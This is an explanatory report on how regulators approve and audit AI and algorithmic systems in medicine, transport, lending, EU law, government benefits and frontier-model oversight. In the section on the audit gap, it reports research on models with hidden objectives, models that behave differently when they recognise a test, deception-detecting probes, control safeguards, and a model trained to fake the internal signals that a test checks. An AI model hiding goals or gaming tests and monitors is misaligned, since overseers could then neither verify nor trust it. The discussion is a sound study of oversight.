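A plan for the stroke program might allow the company to retrain it on images from new scanners. The company could commit to releasing the new version only if it finds at least 95% of strokes in a fixed set of test scans, with no more false alarms than before. Using the program to look for tumours would be a new purpose, so it would need another application.

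Such a plan is only as reliable as its test, and a company that reuses the same scans could tune its program to them. To prevent this, the FDA could require new test cases for each major change or have someone outside the company hold the test scans.

Monitoring would help catch problems that the test misses. A scoping review cited by Konrad and colleagues found that only 9.0% of FDA documents on AI devices contained a prospective post-market surveillance study, which follows a device's performance after it goes on sale. This does not mean that the other devices went unmonitored, because a company may monitor a device without mentioning it in these documents. Manufacturers must also report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused.

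Those reports depend on someone noticing the device's part in the harm. If the stroke program and the radiologist both miss a stroke, the hospital may never connect the outcome to the software. A planned study would compare the program's answers with later diagnoses, including cases where nobody complained.

### What each regulator accepts instead

| Sector | Evidence accepted in place of a readable model | Role of proof | After an update |
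|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, under EASA's guidance and proposal | Records of data and training, tests, suitable explanations and limits on critical uses | Optional, and useful where a precise specification exists | Controlled change; no learning in service |
| Cars, under UN rules | Hazard analysis, audits of the manufacturer and driving tests | None required | Approval again if the update affects an approved function |
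| Cars, under US federal law | The manufacturer's own certification that the car meets general vehicle standards | None required | No approval first; investigation and recall if problems appear |
| Medical devices, under FDA clearance | Performance comparable to a device already on sale | None required | New application for significant changes, unless an approved plan covers them |

Konrad and colleagues defend this general approach by comparing AI with human experts. A hospital lets a surgeon operate without a theory of how her brain makes decisions. It relies on exams, supervised practice and records of her results, and it can stop her from operating. They propose that an AI system for a sensitive use should likewise have a defined purpose, independent checks, monitoring, a responsible party, a way for people to appeal and a procedure for withdrawing it. If any required element is missing,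 they would refuse authorisation, however strong the others are.

By that standard, American driverless cars lack an independent federal check before they enter service, and many FDA-authorised medical devices may lack adequate monitoring afterwards. EASA's proposal covers both stages, but it has not yet been used to approve a learned system whose failure could bring down an aircraft.

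## Must models that decide about people be transparent?

The rules for aircraft, cars and medical devices mainly protect people from injury. A model that helps decide who gets a loan or a welfare payment can cause a different harm, by wrongly refusing someone who then does not know what to dispute. Lawmakers could require a transparent model, an explanation of each decision, or only that the organisation manage its model well.

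### Reasons for refusing credit

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses an application must send an adverse-action notice, normally within 30 days. The notice must state the main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them, and a reason such as "You did not reach our minimum score" is not specific enough.

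These notices explain a decision, not a model. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason. The commentary also suggests two ways of picking reasons from a credit score. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. On a hypothetical scorecard with a pass mark of 60, the two methods disagree:

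| Factor | Refused applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 20 | 24 | 31 |
| Length of credit history | 10 | 17 | 16 |
| Share of credit limit in use | 15 | 20 | 23 |
| Total | 45 | 61 | 70 |

The main reason is the length of the applicant's credit history under the first method, where it fell 7 points short, and payment history under the second, where it fell 11 points short. So even a fully readable scorecard has no single correct explanation. A black-box model may not even assign points to each factor, so the lender has to estimate them with a post-hoc method such as SHAP, which may get them wrong.

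In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, told lenders that they could not use a complex algorithm if it left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons for their decisions. According to a passage quoted by the law firm Krieg DeVault, a lender could not excuse itself by saying that its technology was too complicated or opaque to understand. The CFPB also warned that lenders must be able to check the accuracy of post-hoc explanations, which might be impossible for less interpretable models. Lenders could still use a black-box model, but only if they could show that the reasons they gave were accurate.

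The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, along with a later one on the same notices, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. Lenders must still give reasons, because withdrawing guidance does not change the statute or the regulation. But the CFPB no longer publicly holds that opacity can make a credit model unlawful.

In April 2026 the CFPB changed Regulation B. The core changes listed in National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* do not include adverse-action notices, but they do end liability under the regulation for "disparate impact", which means harm to a protected group from a practice that looks neutral. An investigator could look for disparate impact in a black-box model by comparing refusal rates, without understanding how the model worked. Now a neutral factor breaks the federal credit rule only if it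 works as a proxy for something like race and somebody designed or applied it intending to favour or harm a group. Refusal rates alone can't show intent, so records of how the lender built its model matter more.

The change took effect on 21 July 2026 but leaves state laws and the Fair Housing Act as they were, according to Mondaq's *CFPB’s Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement*. So people can still bring disparate-impact claims over loans secured on a home, such as the home-equity credit lines in the FICO contest. The Federal Reserve has warned that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending, as reported in PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026).

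Other rules give applicants access to the data instead of the model. If a consumer report contributed to a refusal, the lender must name the company that supplied it. Colorado will go further from 1 January 2027. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that the state's banks will have to disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers, show them all the data the AI used to refuse a loan or account, and let them correct mistakes. The rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection (PYMNTS, *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*, 2026). Someone whose file shows the wrong income can spot the error without understanding the model, but access to the data helps much less if the data are right and the model is wrong.

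### What American bank supervisors ask for

Bank supervisors worry instead that a bad model could lead a bank into losses or poor decisions. For 15 years, their main guidance on models was SR 11-7, issued in 2011. On 17 April 2026, three federal agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

The new guidance defines a model as "a complex quantitative method, system, or approach" that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. It excludes simple arithmetic, as well as fixed rules and software that aren't based on such theories. A footnote also excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which can take actions on its own. The guidance therefore leaves out both the simplest systems, such as a handwritten rule to "refuse anyone with three missed payments", and some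 of the most opaque, such as a language model that reads loan applications.

The guidance covers regressions, boosted trees and ordinary neural networks for tabular data, which fall in between. A short scorecard learned from past loans is harder to classify, because adding up its points is simple arithmetic but the points were set using statistical theory. The tabular foundation models that led the accuracy rankings in 2026 are also unclear, since the guidance does not define "generative".

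Under the guidance, a bank should examine the design and assumptions of each model covered, compare the model's predictions with real outcomes, and keep monitoring it. If the theory behind a model is hard to evaluate, the bank may find it more practical to use interpretability measures or compare the model with others. For instance, it could compare a black-box loan model with a scorecard. If the two were equally accurate, the guidance would not require the bank to switch to the scorecard.

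The guidance gives banks a mild incentive to use simple models. It treats complexity as a source of risk and calls for more rigorous testing of complex models, so a simple one should be cheaper to manage. But supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring the guidance. The agencies can still act against violations of law and unsafe practices that result from poor management of models.

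The guidance is also now aimed mainly at banks with over $30 billion in assets, whereas the old threshold was $1 billion, according to *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) by the law firm Orrick. Orrick adds that the agencies dropped the detailed discussion of checking a model's code and put less weight on keeping the people who validate a model separate from those who build it.

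The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), one of the three agencies, has since addressed the AI that the April guidance left out. OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), issued on 4 November, introduces a framework for the agency's examiners. PYMNTS's *OCC Gives Bank Examiners a New Playbook for Reviewing AI* (2026) attributes the name to a September executive order that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government usage. The framework creates no new requirements or supervisory expectations, according to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*.

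Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a framework that sorts uses of AI into four levels of risk and puts instant credit decisions in the highest. The ability to explain or trace outputs is one of several factors. Others include how far a decision can be reversed and how much the system can do alone. In the OCC's own example, a simple rule-based program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write drafts. The simple program could send money to the wrong place even though anyone could read its rules.

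The OCC also expects human reviewers to have the knowledge and power to reject what the AI proposes, so a reviewer who just clicks "approve" does not count. People in the experiments described earlier often failed to correct a model's mistakes, so a bank would be wise to test its reviewers as well as its model.

### Indian and British banks, and securities markets

India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), came closer to a transparency rule, then moved away from it. The June 2026 draft of its *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* defined explainability as a model's ability to express the important factors behind its results in an understandable way. Each lender would set its own threshold for explainability, with a higher one for models that greatly affect customers. Lenders could still use a model that could not be fully explained, but with extra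 testing, checks on its outputs and limits on its use. The draft also suggested that lenders consider restricting model complexity to reduce bias.

The RBI issued the final guidance on 3 December 2026. It gives lenders more freedom and sets no date for compliance, according to Mint's *RBI makes bank boards accountable for AI model risks, allows more flexibility*. The draft counted even a loan-pricing spreadsheet as a model if it affected business decisions. The final version, much like the American guidance, excludes fixed, rule-based systems with no statistical or similar theory behind them. Unlike the American guidance, it covers generative and agentic AI.

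Indian lenders often buy models whose inner workings the supplier keeps secret. Kumari (2026), in *RBI eases third-party model validation norms, sets additional AI safeguards*, reports that a lender without access to a model's design or training data may validate it from its outputs. The lender can test the outputs against benchmarks set in advance, check that they are stable, and back-test the model, for example by giving it the applications received three years ago and comparing the predicted defaults with what happened. The lender remains accountable for the results even if the supplier won't disclose how the model works.

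Back-testing can miss serious errors in lending, because a lender knows the outcomes only of loans it made. Suppose it has always refused people who recently changed jobs, and the new model also rates them as very risky. The records contain almost no such borrowers, so the back-test can't show that many would have repaid. The pneumonia records failed to show the danger of asthma for a similar reason. A lender that could read the model would at least see how it treats a change of job and could investigate.

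Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, has applied its own principles on model risk since May 2024. They are aimed at banks with permission to use internal models to calculate how much capital they need. A model that is hard to interpret may count as more complex and so need closer supervision. Banks should also consider similar controls for complex decision rules that don't qualify as models but have a large effect on the business. The principles are wider in scope than the American approach, but they still allow banks to use black-box models.

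The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) published a toolkit for supervisors of capital markets, where decisions are more about trading and investment advice than loans. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, the toolkit lists explainability and interpretability among the principles for using AI. IOSCO warns that unintended behaviour and the cause of an incident can be harder to detect when a system is difficult to interpret. It recommends oversight proportionate to risk, and the summary mentions no ban on opaque models.

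### What "sufficiently transparent" means in the EU

The European Union's AI Act, which is binding law, classes many systems that decide about people as high-risk, including those that assess creditworthiness, select job applicants or determine who can receive public benefits. Article 13 requires the developer (the "provider") to design such a system to be "sufficiently transparent" for the organisation using it (the "deployer") to interpret its output and use it appropriately.

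This requires much less than a model people can read. If a model gives a loan applicant a 12% chance of default, the bank needs to know what the figure means, how accurate such predictions are, which groups the model works less well for, and when not to trust it. Article 13 requires instructions that cover points like these. The provider must also describe any features that help explain an output, but only "where applicable". A provider could supply all this information for a black-box model.

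Article 14, on human oversight, similarly requires that the people who oversee a system be able to interpret its output correctly, for example with available interpretation tools. This allows post-hoc explanations, despite their weaknesses. Article 13 does not say that a bank must know which factors produced a 12% risk to interpret it properly. Someone could argue that it must, and courts have not yet had to decide.

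Under Article 86, a person who suffers a significant adverse decision based on a listed high-risk system has the right to ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but not to see the model. For example, a refused borrower could learn that the bank used a risk score, that the score was decisive, and that high debts were the main reason.

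A court ruling on an older law suggests how detailed such an explanation might be. A mobile phone company in Austria refused someone a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The customer asked how the check worked, relying on the General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people a right to meaningful information about automated decisions. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The court said it might be enough to explain how far different personal data would have changed the result, but not to hand over a complex formula.

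A company could give that kind of explanation for a black box by changing one input at a time and rerunning the model. A company that published a transparent model could still break the rule if its customers could not understand the formula. European law concerns whether the affected person understands the decision, whereas Rudin wants an expert to be able to check the whole model.

### Who checks the provider?

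Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment under Article 43. For credit, hiring, public benefits and most other listed uses, the provider does this itself, without outside certification. It checks its quality management system, examines its technical documents against the Act's requirements, and confirms that the design process and the plan for later monitoring match those documents.

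Outside bodies have a larger role in assessing some other AI systems. Providers of some biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, need an outside assessment if they have not fully applied the official standards. AI in products such as medical devices goes through the product's existing assessment procedure, which often involves an outside body.

The vagueness of Article 13 matters more under self-assessment, because the provider judges whether its own system is transparent enough. Harmonised standards are supposed to make the requirement more precise. Once the EU has cited a standard in the Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the part of the Act that the standard covers. The European Commission originally wanted the standards by April 2025, but the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed that date. The first draft, on quality management, went out for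 public comment only in October 2025. Another draft covers record-keeping, transparency and human oversight.

The late standards were a main reason for postponing the high-risk duties, which were due to apply from August 2026. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until December 2027, a European bank's choice between a scorecard and a black-box model depends mainly on data-protection law and banking rules.

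### When a government uses the model

The case for transparency is stronger when the government uses the model, because someone refused a state benefit usually cannot apply elsewhere, whereas a refused borrower can try another bank.

In the United States, a White House memorandum of April 2025, M-25-21, sets minimum practices for federal agencies that use "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or other significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test the system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it, train the staff who operate it and provide human oversight. Affected people should have access to a human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate. If an agency cannot meet these requirements, it must stop using the system unless a senior official grants a waiver.

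The memorandum doesn't require a readable model. An agency without access to the source code or data must test in other ways, for instance by querying the system and observing the answers. The RBI allows something similar for private lenders. A federal agency could therefore use a secret commercial model to help decide who receives a benefit, if it tested the outputs and met the other requirements.

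Courts have sometimes demanded more. The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to look for possible fraud in benefits, taxes and employment. It combined records from many public bodies, including those on work, debts, housing and benefits, and flagged people for investigation. The government kept the risk model and its indicators secret, arguing that people could otherwise change their behaviour to avoid detection. People were not automatically told they had been flagged.

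In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but found that the law was not transparent and verifiable enough to justify such a large intrusion into people's lives. The state denied that SyRI used deep learning, but the judges could not check this because they had not seen the model.

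SyRI may have been simple enough for any official to follow. The court objected to its secrecy and lack of safeguards, and did not rule that governments must use models people can read. Disclosing a simple model would have met part of the objection, but people flagged by a large neural network would have learned very little from its disclosure.

France's Constitutional Council went further in June 2018, in a ruling on administrative decisions made entirely by algorithm. The authority must control its algorithm well enough to explain to the affected person, in detail and intelligibly, how it handled their case. It may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can change its own rules without the authority's control and approval. If legal secrecy prevents the authority from disclosing how the algorithm works, it may not use the algorithm as the sole basis for a decision. These conditions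 would be hard to meet with a large neural network. But they no longer apply in the same way once an official genuinely takes part in the decision, and the condition on algorithms that change their own rules does not rule out a model that stays fixed after training.

### Does any rule require the transparent model?

None of these rules requires a lender or an agency to use a transparent model, even when one is as accurate as a black-box model. The French ruling comes closest for public decisions, and the CFPB's withdrawn circular came closest for loans, but both depend on whether the organisation can explain its decisions, and neither requires it to look for a simpler model first. A bank that found the seven-leaf tree as accurate as its neural network on its own loans could lawfully keep the neural network, as long as it gave refused applicants accurate reasons and met its other legal duties.

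## How can a regulator check a developer's evidence?

Much of the evidence regulators see comes from the companies they are judging. European providers of credit models assess their own products, and Waymo compiles its own comparison with human drivers. To check this evidence, a regulator needs enough access to test it and a way to confirm that the tested model is the one customers use. The people checking it must also be independent of the developer and able to understand the system.

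### What each level of access allows

The company in the earlier example says its diagnostic model missed 2% of cases in a test on 10,000 patients. An agency can measure the model's error rate on patients it chooses, even if it can only send scans to the model and read its answers. This works equally well for a scorecard and a neural network.

It doesn't show whether the company reported its own tests fairly. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 patients were ill, and the model really misses 3% of ill patients. It would still have about an 11% chance of missing 2% or fewer in this test. A company that tried 20 equally good versions, with independent errors, would have about a 90% chance of getting at least one such result, and could publish only that one. An inspector would need records of every test to notice this, and would need the training data to check whether it included any of the test patients.

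Checking other claims requires access to the model's parameters, or weights. For example, a language model may refuse to explain how to make a poison. A little further training can often remove such refusals, so an examiner with the weights can find out whether the model still contains the information.

| Access | What an inspector can do | Claims this helps to test |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Send inputs and read outputs | The model has a certain ability, or a certain error rate on given cases |
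| Queries and documents | Also read test reports and descriptions of the design | The company followed its procedures, if the documents are accurate |
| Weights | Measure activity inside the model, alter it or train it further | Safety training removed a dangerous ability instead of hiding it |
| Training data and internal records | Search the data and compare published results with everything the company ran | The test cases were new to the model, and the company reported all its results |

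### The audit gap

*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) compares the access that AI rules assume with the access outside evaluators have, and calls the difference the "audit gap". The position paper covers 21 laws, guidelines and company frameworks, and ranks access on five levels: queries, documents, signals from inside the model, full access to weights and training data, and state inspection under special legal powers.

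For each instrument, they estimate the level of access that its accepted evidence assumes (*A*) and the level that evaluators can get (*V*). They base *V* on the access that four organisations, including Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American non-profit METR, routinely received under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025. An instrument is green if *V* is at least as high as *A*, amber if *V* is lower but special access arrangements could close the gap, and red if closing it would take access that evaluators don't yet have at scale.

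| Access assumed | Instruments | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | EU code of practice for general-purpose models; two documents from the US standards agency NIST; guidelines from Australia, Japan and Saudi Arabia; Council of Europe convention; OECD recommendation | Amber |
| Queries | Singapore's framework and its AI Verify tests | Part green, part amber |
| Queries and documents | EU AI Act, Article 55 (the most powerful general-purpose models); South Korea's AI Basic Act; India's guidelines; Canada's voluntary code | Amber |
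| Queries and documents | California's SB 53 | Red |
| Documents and some internal signals | EU AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | Red |
| Weights and documents | California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed | Red |
| Queries, plus extra access for particular bodies | Britain's voluntary evaluations; China's rules on generative AI; AI companies' own safety frameworks | Amber |
| None listed | United Arab Emirates strategy | Amber |
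| None listed | UN General Assembly resolution | None |

No instrument is fully green. Singapore's comes closest because its tests mostly cover properties that can be measured by querying the system, such as bias and robustness to specified inputs.

The colours depend heavily on judgment and do not follow from the stated rule. Evaluators can already query models, so an instrument that assumes only query access should be green, yet eight such instruments are amber. Seth and Sankarapu seem instead to be asking whether the accepted evidence could establish everything the instrument is meant to address. Even then, SB 53 and Article 55 assume the same access but get different colours.

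SB 53 requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks and publish summaries. Seth and Sankarapu code the law red because they infer that these reports mean little unless a developer can show that its model has no hidden objectives. They also say the law has no civil penalties, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) lists penalties of up to $1 million. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that their coding is partly normative and that they checked only four of the 21 instruments against the original text.

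In a check of the result, changing the colours of the five most debatable amber instruments still left a gap for claims about hidden properties, but only because the check kept the assumption that queries cannot establish such claims. That assumption affects the result more than any of the 21 codings. There is good reason for it, since models may behave differently when they recognise a test, so good behaviour in tests cannot prove that a model has no hidden goal.

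There is some evidence that deeper access helps. In a 2025 experiment by Anthropic, which Seth and Sankarapu cite, researchers trained a language model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that had the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. The teams with more access had more ways to search, but one failure doesn't prove that queries are never enough.

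Seth and Sankarapu also cite a probe that read a model's internal numbers and caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses, with false alarms on 1% of ordinary ones. An inspector could use it to choose which responses to examine, but if deception were rare, most of the responses it flagged would be false alarms. If one response in 10,000 were deceptive, a million responses would include 100 deceptive ones. The probe would flag at least 95 of them, along with about 10,000 honest ones.

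Some researchers would control how a model is used so that the risk stays low even if it has a hidden harmful goal. For instance, a separate system could check each action before it takes effect. A regulator could then inspect these safeguards and try to break them. Seth and Sankarapu reply that this limits the risk only while the safeguards work, and that laws often require evidence about the model itself.

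### Is this the model in use?

The simplest way to identify a model is a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 256 bits. Changing one weight from 0.37 to 0.38 changes about half of those bits, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. An agency can record the hash of the weights it approved and calculate it again at a later inspection to check that they haven't changed, which takes little effort.

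Comparing hashes works well for software installed in an aircraft or a medical device. A language model usually runs on the developer's own servers, so the developer could show inspectors the approved file and use another to answer customers. The weights are only part of the system. The developer can also change the hidden instructions it gives the model, the filters on its answers or the tools it can use, so the agency needs hashes of these too. Even a harmless change produces a new hash, so a mismatch doesn't show that the system has become less safe.

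A company that builds on another firm's model has less control. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the supplier may update the model without notice. A government office that uses a language model to assess contract bids might therefore test one version in March and rely on another in April.

Hardware attestation can link a hash to a running machine. Some processors have an "enclave", an isolated area that even the machine's operator should not be able to read or alter. The process has three main steps:

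1. The processor hashes the program that starts in the enclave, and that program hashes the weights it loads.
2. The processor signs the result with a secret key built into the chip.
3. The regulator checks the signature with the chipmaker's public key and compares the hashes with the approved ones.

In a 2024 benchmark of Nvidia's H100 chip, Zhu, Yin and colleagues found that using a secure enclave slowed typical language-model queries by less than 10%, on models with up to 70 billion parameters. Seth and Sankarapu consider enclaves practical for some tests on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but they think the extra computation would be prohibitive for models with 405 billion or more.

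Attestation is trustworthy only if the chip's key stays secret. In October 2025 researchers extracted these keys from Intel and AMD server processors with equipment costing less than $1,000. The attack, called TEE.fail, requires physical access to the server, which a developer has if it owns the machines. A regulator might therefore also need tamper-evident seals, inspections or a data centre that the developer doesn't control.

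A zero-knowledge proof can replace trust in the chip with mathematics. The developer first publishes a commitment *c*, which works like a hash and fixes the weights *w* without revealing them. When the model turns an input *x* into an answer *y*, the developer also produces a proof that

there is a *w* such that commit(*w*) = *c* and *f*(*w*, *x*) = *y*

The regulator can check this proof without learning the weights, but producing it takes far more computation than running the model. Sun, Li and Zhang reported in 2024 that their system, zkLLM, could prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter language model in under 15 minutes. An ordinary run takes about a second or less. The proof was under 200 kilobytes, which made it easy to send and store. Later systems may be faster, but the leading general-purpose models are probably many times larger than the one tested.

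An agency could reduce the computing time by checking a sample. The developer would first commit to all its answers, and the agency would then request proofs for 300 chosen at random. By the rule of three, the agency would have about a 95% chance of catching a developer who used a different model for 1% of its answers. At 15 minutes each, the 300 proofs would take about three days of computing.

All these methods show which model ran, but not whether it is safe. A model that misses half of all tumours can still have a correct hash, a genuine attestation and a valid zero-knowledge proof.

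Seth and Sankarapu suggest also using enclaves for safety tests, so that an outsider could examine a model without taking its weights away. The developer would make a specific claim, such as that the model reliably refuses to give detailed help with biological weapons. It would support the claim with a probe of the model's internal numbers, an experiment that disables the parts thought to cause the refusals, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. An independent verifier would repeat each test inside the enclave, using minimum pass marks that the developer could not lower. The verifier would publish the outcome even if the tests failed.

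So far this is only a proposal. A developer could pass the tests by training a model to give the expected internal signals without making it safer. Seth and Sankarapu hope that using three different tests would make this harder, but they have no results showing that it would.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

Companies normally choose and pay their own financial auditors, and AI developers are likely to choose and pay the auditors who check their systems. An auditor who hopes to be rehired has a reason to be lenient, even if nobody asks for it.

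Illinois's SB 315 is the first American law to require independent audits of large AI developers. According to Latham & Watkins, it bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and it bars fees that depend on the audit's result. The auditor must also disclose its staff's conflicts of interest. But the developer still hires the auditor, so a strict auditor may lose the next contract.

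California's AB 1405 has more detailed rules for AI auditors, as described in Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or accept an audit if a financial, business or employment interest would be expected to impair their objectivity. They also may not assign anyone who, within the past 12 months, was responsible at the company for what is being audited. They must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, which would help an investigator if a model later caused harm.

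Evaluators who rely on voluntary access have a reason to avoid criticising a developer even if it doesn't pay them, because it can refuse to show them its next model. A public institute with a legal right of access wouldn't need the developer's money or permission, but it would depend on the government for its budget and priorities. In 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States replaced its own safety institute with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Seth and Sankarapu see these changes as part of a move away from checking for catastrophic risks before release.

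### Who is qualified to check?

Public institutes have very different resources. Britain started the body that became AISI with £100 million in 2023. In 2024, the US Congress provided up to $10 million for the institute that CAISI later replaced. Neither figure is a current budget. The European Commission's AI Office had over 125 staff in 2025, but they included lawyers, economists and administrators as well as technical experts.

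AISI had evaluated more than 30 advanced models by the end of 2025, which shows that a public body can do this work. According to Seth and Sankarapu, it usually tested models by querying them, and developers voluntarily gave it deeper access to some. Its published reports described how models behaved in tests, but usually did not include tests of their internal workings that others could repeat.

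Illinois will rely on private auditors, and legislators disagreed about whether enough good ones existed. WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* reports that when the bill was in committee, Senate Republican leader John Curran said nothing in it would stop his next-door neighbour from acting as an auditor. Amendments then added qualifications for auditors. TechNet, a group of technology executives, still objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor, replied that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the work, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*.

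The final law requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence" and experience employing or contracting with experts in the safety of these models. Latham & Watkins expects few auditors to qualify at first, because accountants may not understand AI safety and AI researchers may lack audit experience or independence. TechNet's objection remains partly valid. An auditor can learn to check whether a company followed a procedure, but there is no agreed standard for how much testing shows that a language model is safe.

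### Laws and promises on general-purpose models

The main measures differ in whether they are binding and in what they let an outsider check.

| Measure | Binding? | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, with audits from 2028 | Whether a large developer substantially complied with the law |
| California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Yes, but with no required audit | What developers publish about their risk assessments and safety procedures |
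| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | The rules for auditors are; audits are voluntary | Whether a company's controls meet state law, if it commissions an audit |
| EU AI Act | Yes | The model itself, because the European Commission can evaluate it or appoint experts, and can request access that includes source code |
| White House accord | No | Whatever the company lets its outside auditor see |
| Embedded evaluators | No | Possibly training and internal use before a model's release |
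| OpenAI's proposal for safety cases | No | Nothing unless a government or company adopts it |

The Illinois audits apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. Each developer must publish and follow a safety framework in which it sets its own thresholds for catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving, for instance, a biological weapon or a loss of control over the model.

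The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the law, which includes following the developer's own framework. A developer whose framework sets a weak threshold could therefore pass, although it must explain how the framework takes account of recognised standards. The auditor may see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit. Latham & Watkins do not list weights or training data among them, so an auditor might have to argue that they are necessary. The developer can also forbid copying and require the auditor to work on its premises.

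The public will see a summary and a redacted report. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* says the state will get the full report, but Latham & Watkins say it will get a redacted one. If Latham & Watkins are right, officials will have to trust the auditor about anything the company removes. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company covered, $3 million is 0.6% of annual revenue.

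California's two laws, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026, regulate auditors but don't require developers to hire one. From 2029, only registered auditors may audit compliance with the state's AI laws. SB 813 also lets the state designate some of them as Independent Verification Organizations if they demonstrate expertise in AI risk. If someone sues a company over harm from its model, a court may treat an audit under SB 813 as relevant but not conclusive. Companies therefore have a reason to commission an audit and to prefer an auditor who is likely to approve.

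An earlier version of SB 813 would have had the state develop safety standards for auditors to apply. BSA, a software industry group, welcomed amendments in August that removed this part and made clear that audits were optional. However, a law signed the next day requires operators of companion chatbots to undergo independent child-safety audits, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*.

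California may still go further. On 18 September the governor ordered officials to consult experts about placing independent verifiers inside AI companies, having them check the companies' risk assessments, and creating a "kill switch" that the government could verify. The order itself does not give anyone the right to enter a laboratory. Recommendations are due by 16 November 2026.

Some companies have promised to admit outside evaluators voluntarily. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding third-party evaluators, and ANI reported that OpenAI had pledged to do the same. An evaluator inside the company could see failed tests and internal use that a visitor might miss. The evaluators' usefulness will depend on what they may read, whether they can publish their findings, and whether the company can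 dismiss them.

The federal government has also relied on voluntary measures. An executive order in June set up a voluntary government review of new models. On 29 September, six technology companies signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* reports that President Trump described it as a way for companies to "self-police". The accord is not legally enforceable, so a regulator cannot use it to demand an auditor's report. A binding federal law could also affect Illinois, because the state can accept compliance with federal rules that it considers substantially equivalent to its own.

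OpenAI called in September for safety cases before large training runs. These would have to differ from safety cases for finished products. Lee and colleagues give the example of a developer using test results to support a claim that a model cannot perform some harmful task. Before training there is no model to test, and developers often discover a model's abilities only afterwards. The first safety case could therefore cover the security of the weights, the limits on what the model can access during training, and the results that would make the company stop. An outsider could check these arrangements before the run began, but would need continued access to confirm that the company followed them.

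## How could approval rules favour auditable systems?

No law described so far requires developers to use a transparent model whenever it is as accurate as a black box. Proposals to favour auditable systems differ mainly in what an applicant would have to prove. Rudin wants evidence that no readable model would be as good. The computer scientist Stuart Russell wants proof that a system will never do certain things. Drug-style approval would require trial results. Konrad and colleagues would require that people can check, challenge and stop a system in one particular use.

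### A ban with exceptions

Rudin told the Senate that regulators should aim for no black boxes in high-stakes decisions "unless no equally accurate interpretable model can be constructed for this task". She wants interpretability to be the default, which suggests that anyone who wants to use a black box would have to justify it.

Failing to find a readable model doesn't prove that none exists, and a company that has already paid for a neural network has little reason to look hard. So a regulator could define a reasonable search, for instance by requiring the company to run the best current programs for building scorecards, trees and GAMs on the same data and publish the results.

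Outsiders could also search for readable models if they had the data. Rudin points out that NIST, the US standards agency, already tests face-recognition programs that anyone may submit, and she wants it to test other kinds of algorithm. If NIST held loan records securely, university teams could submit readable models for comparison with a bank's black box, and taxpayers would pay for much of the search.

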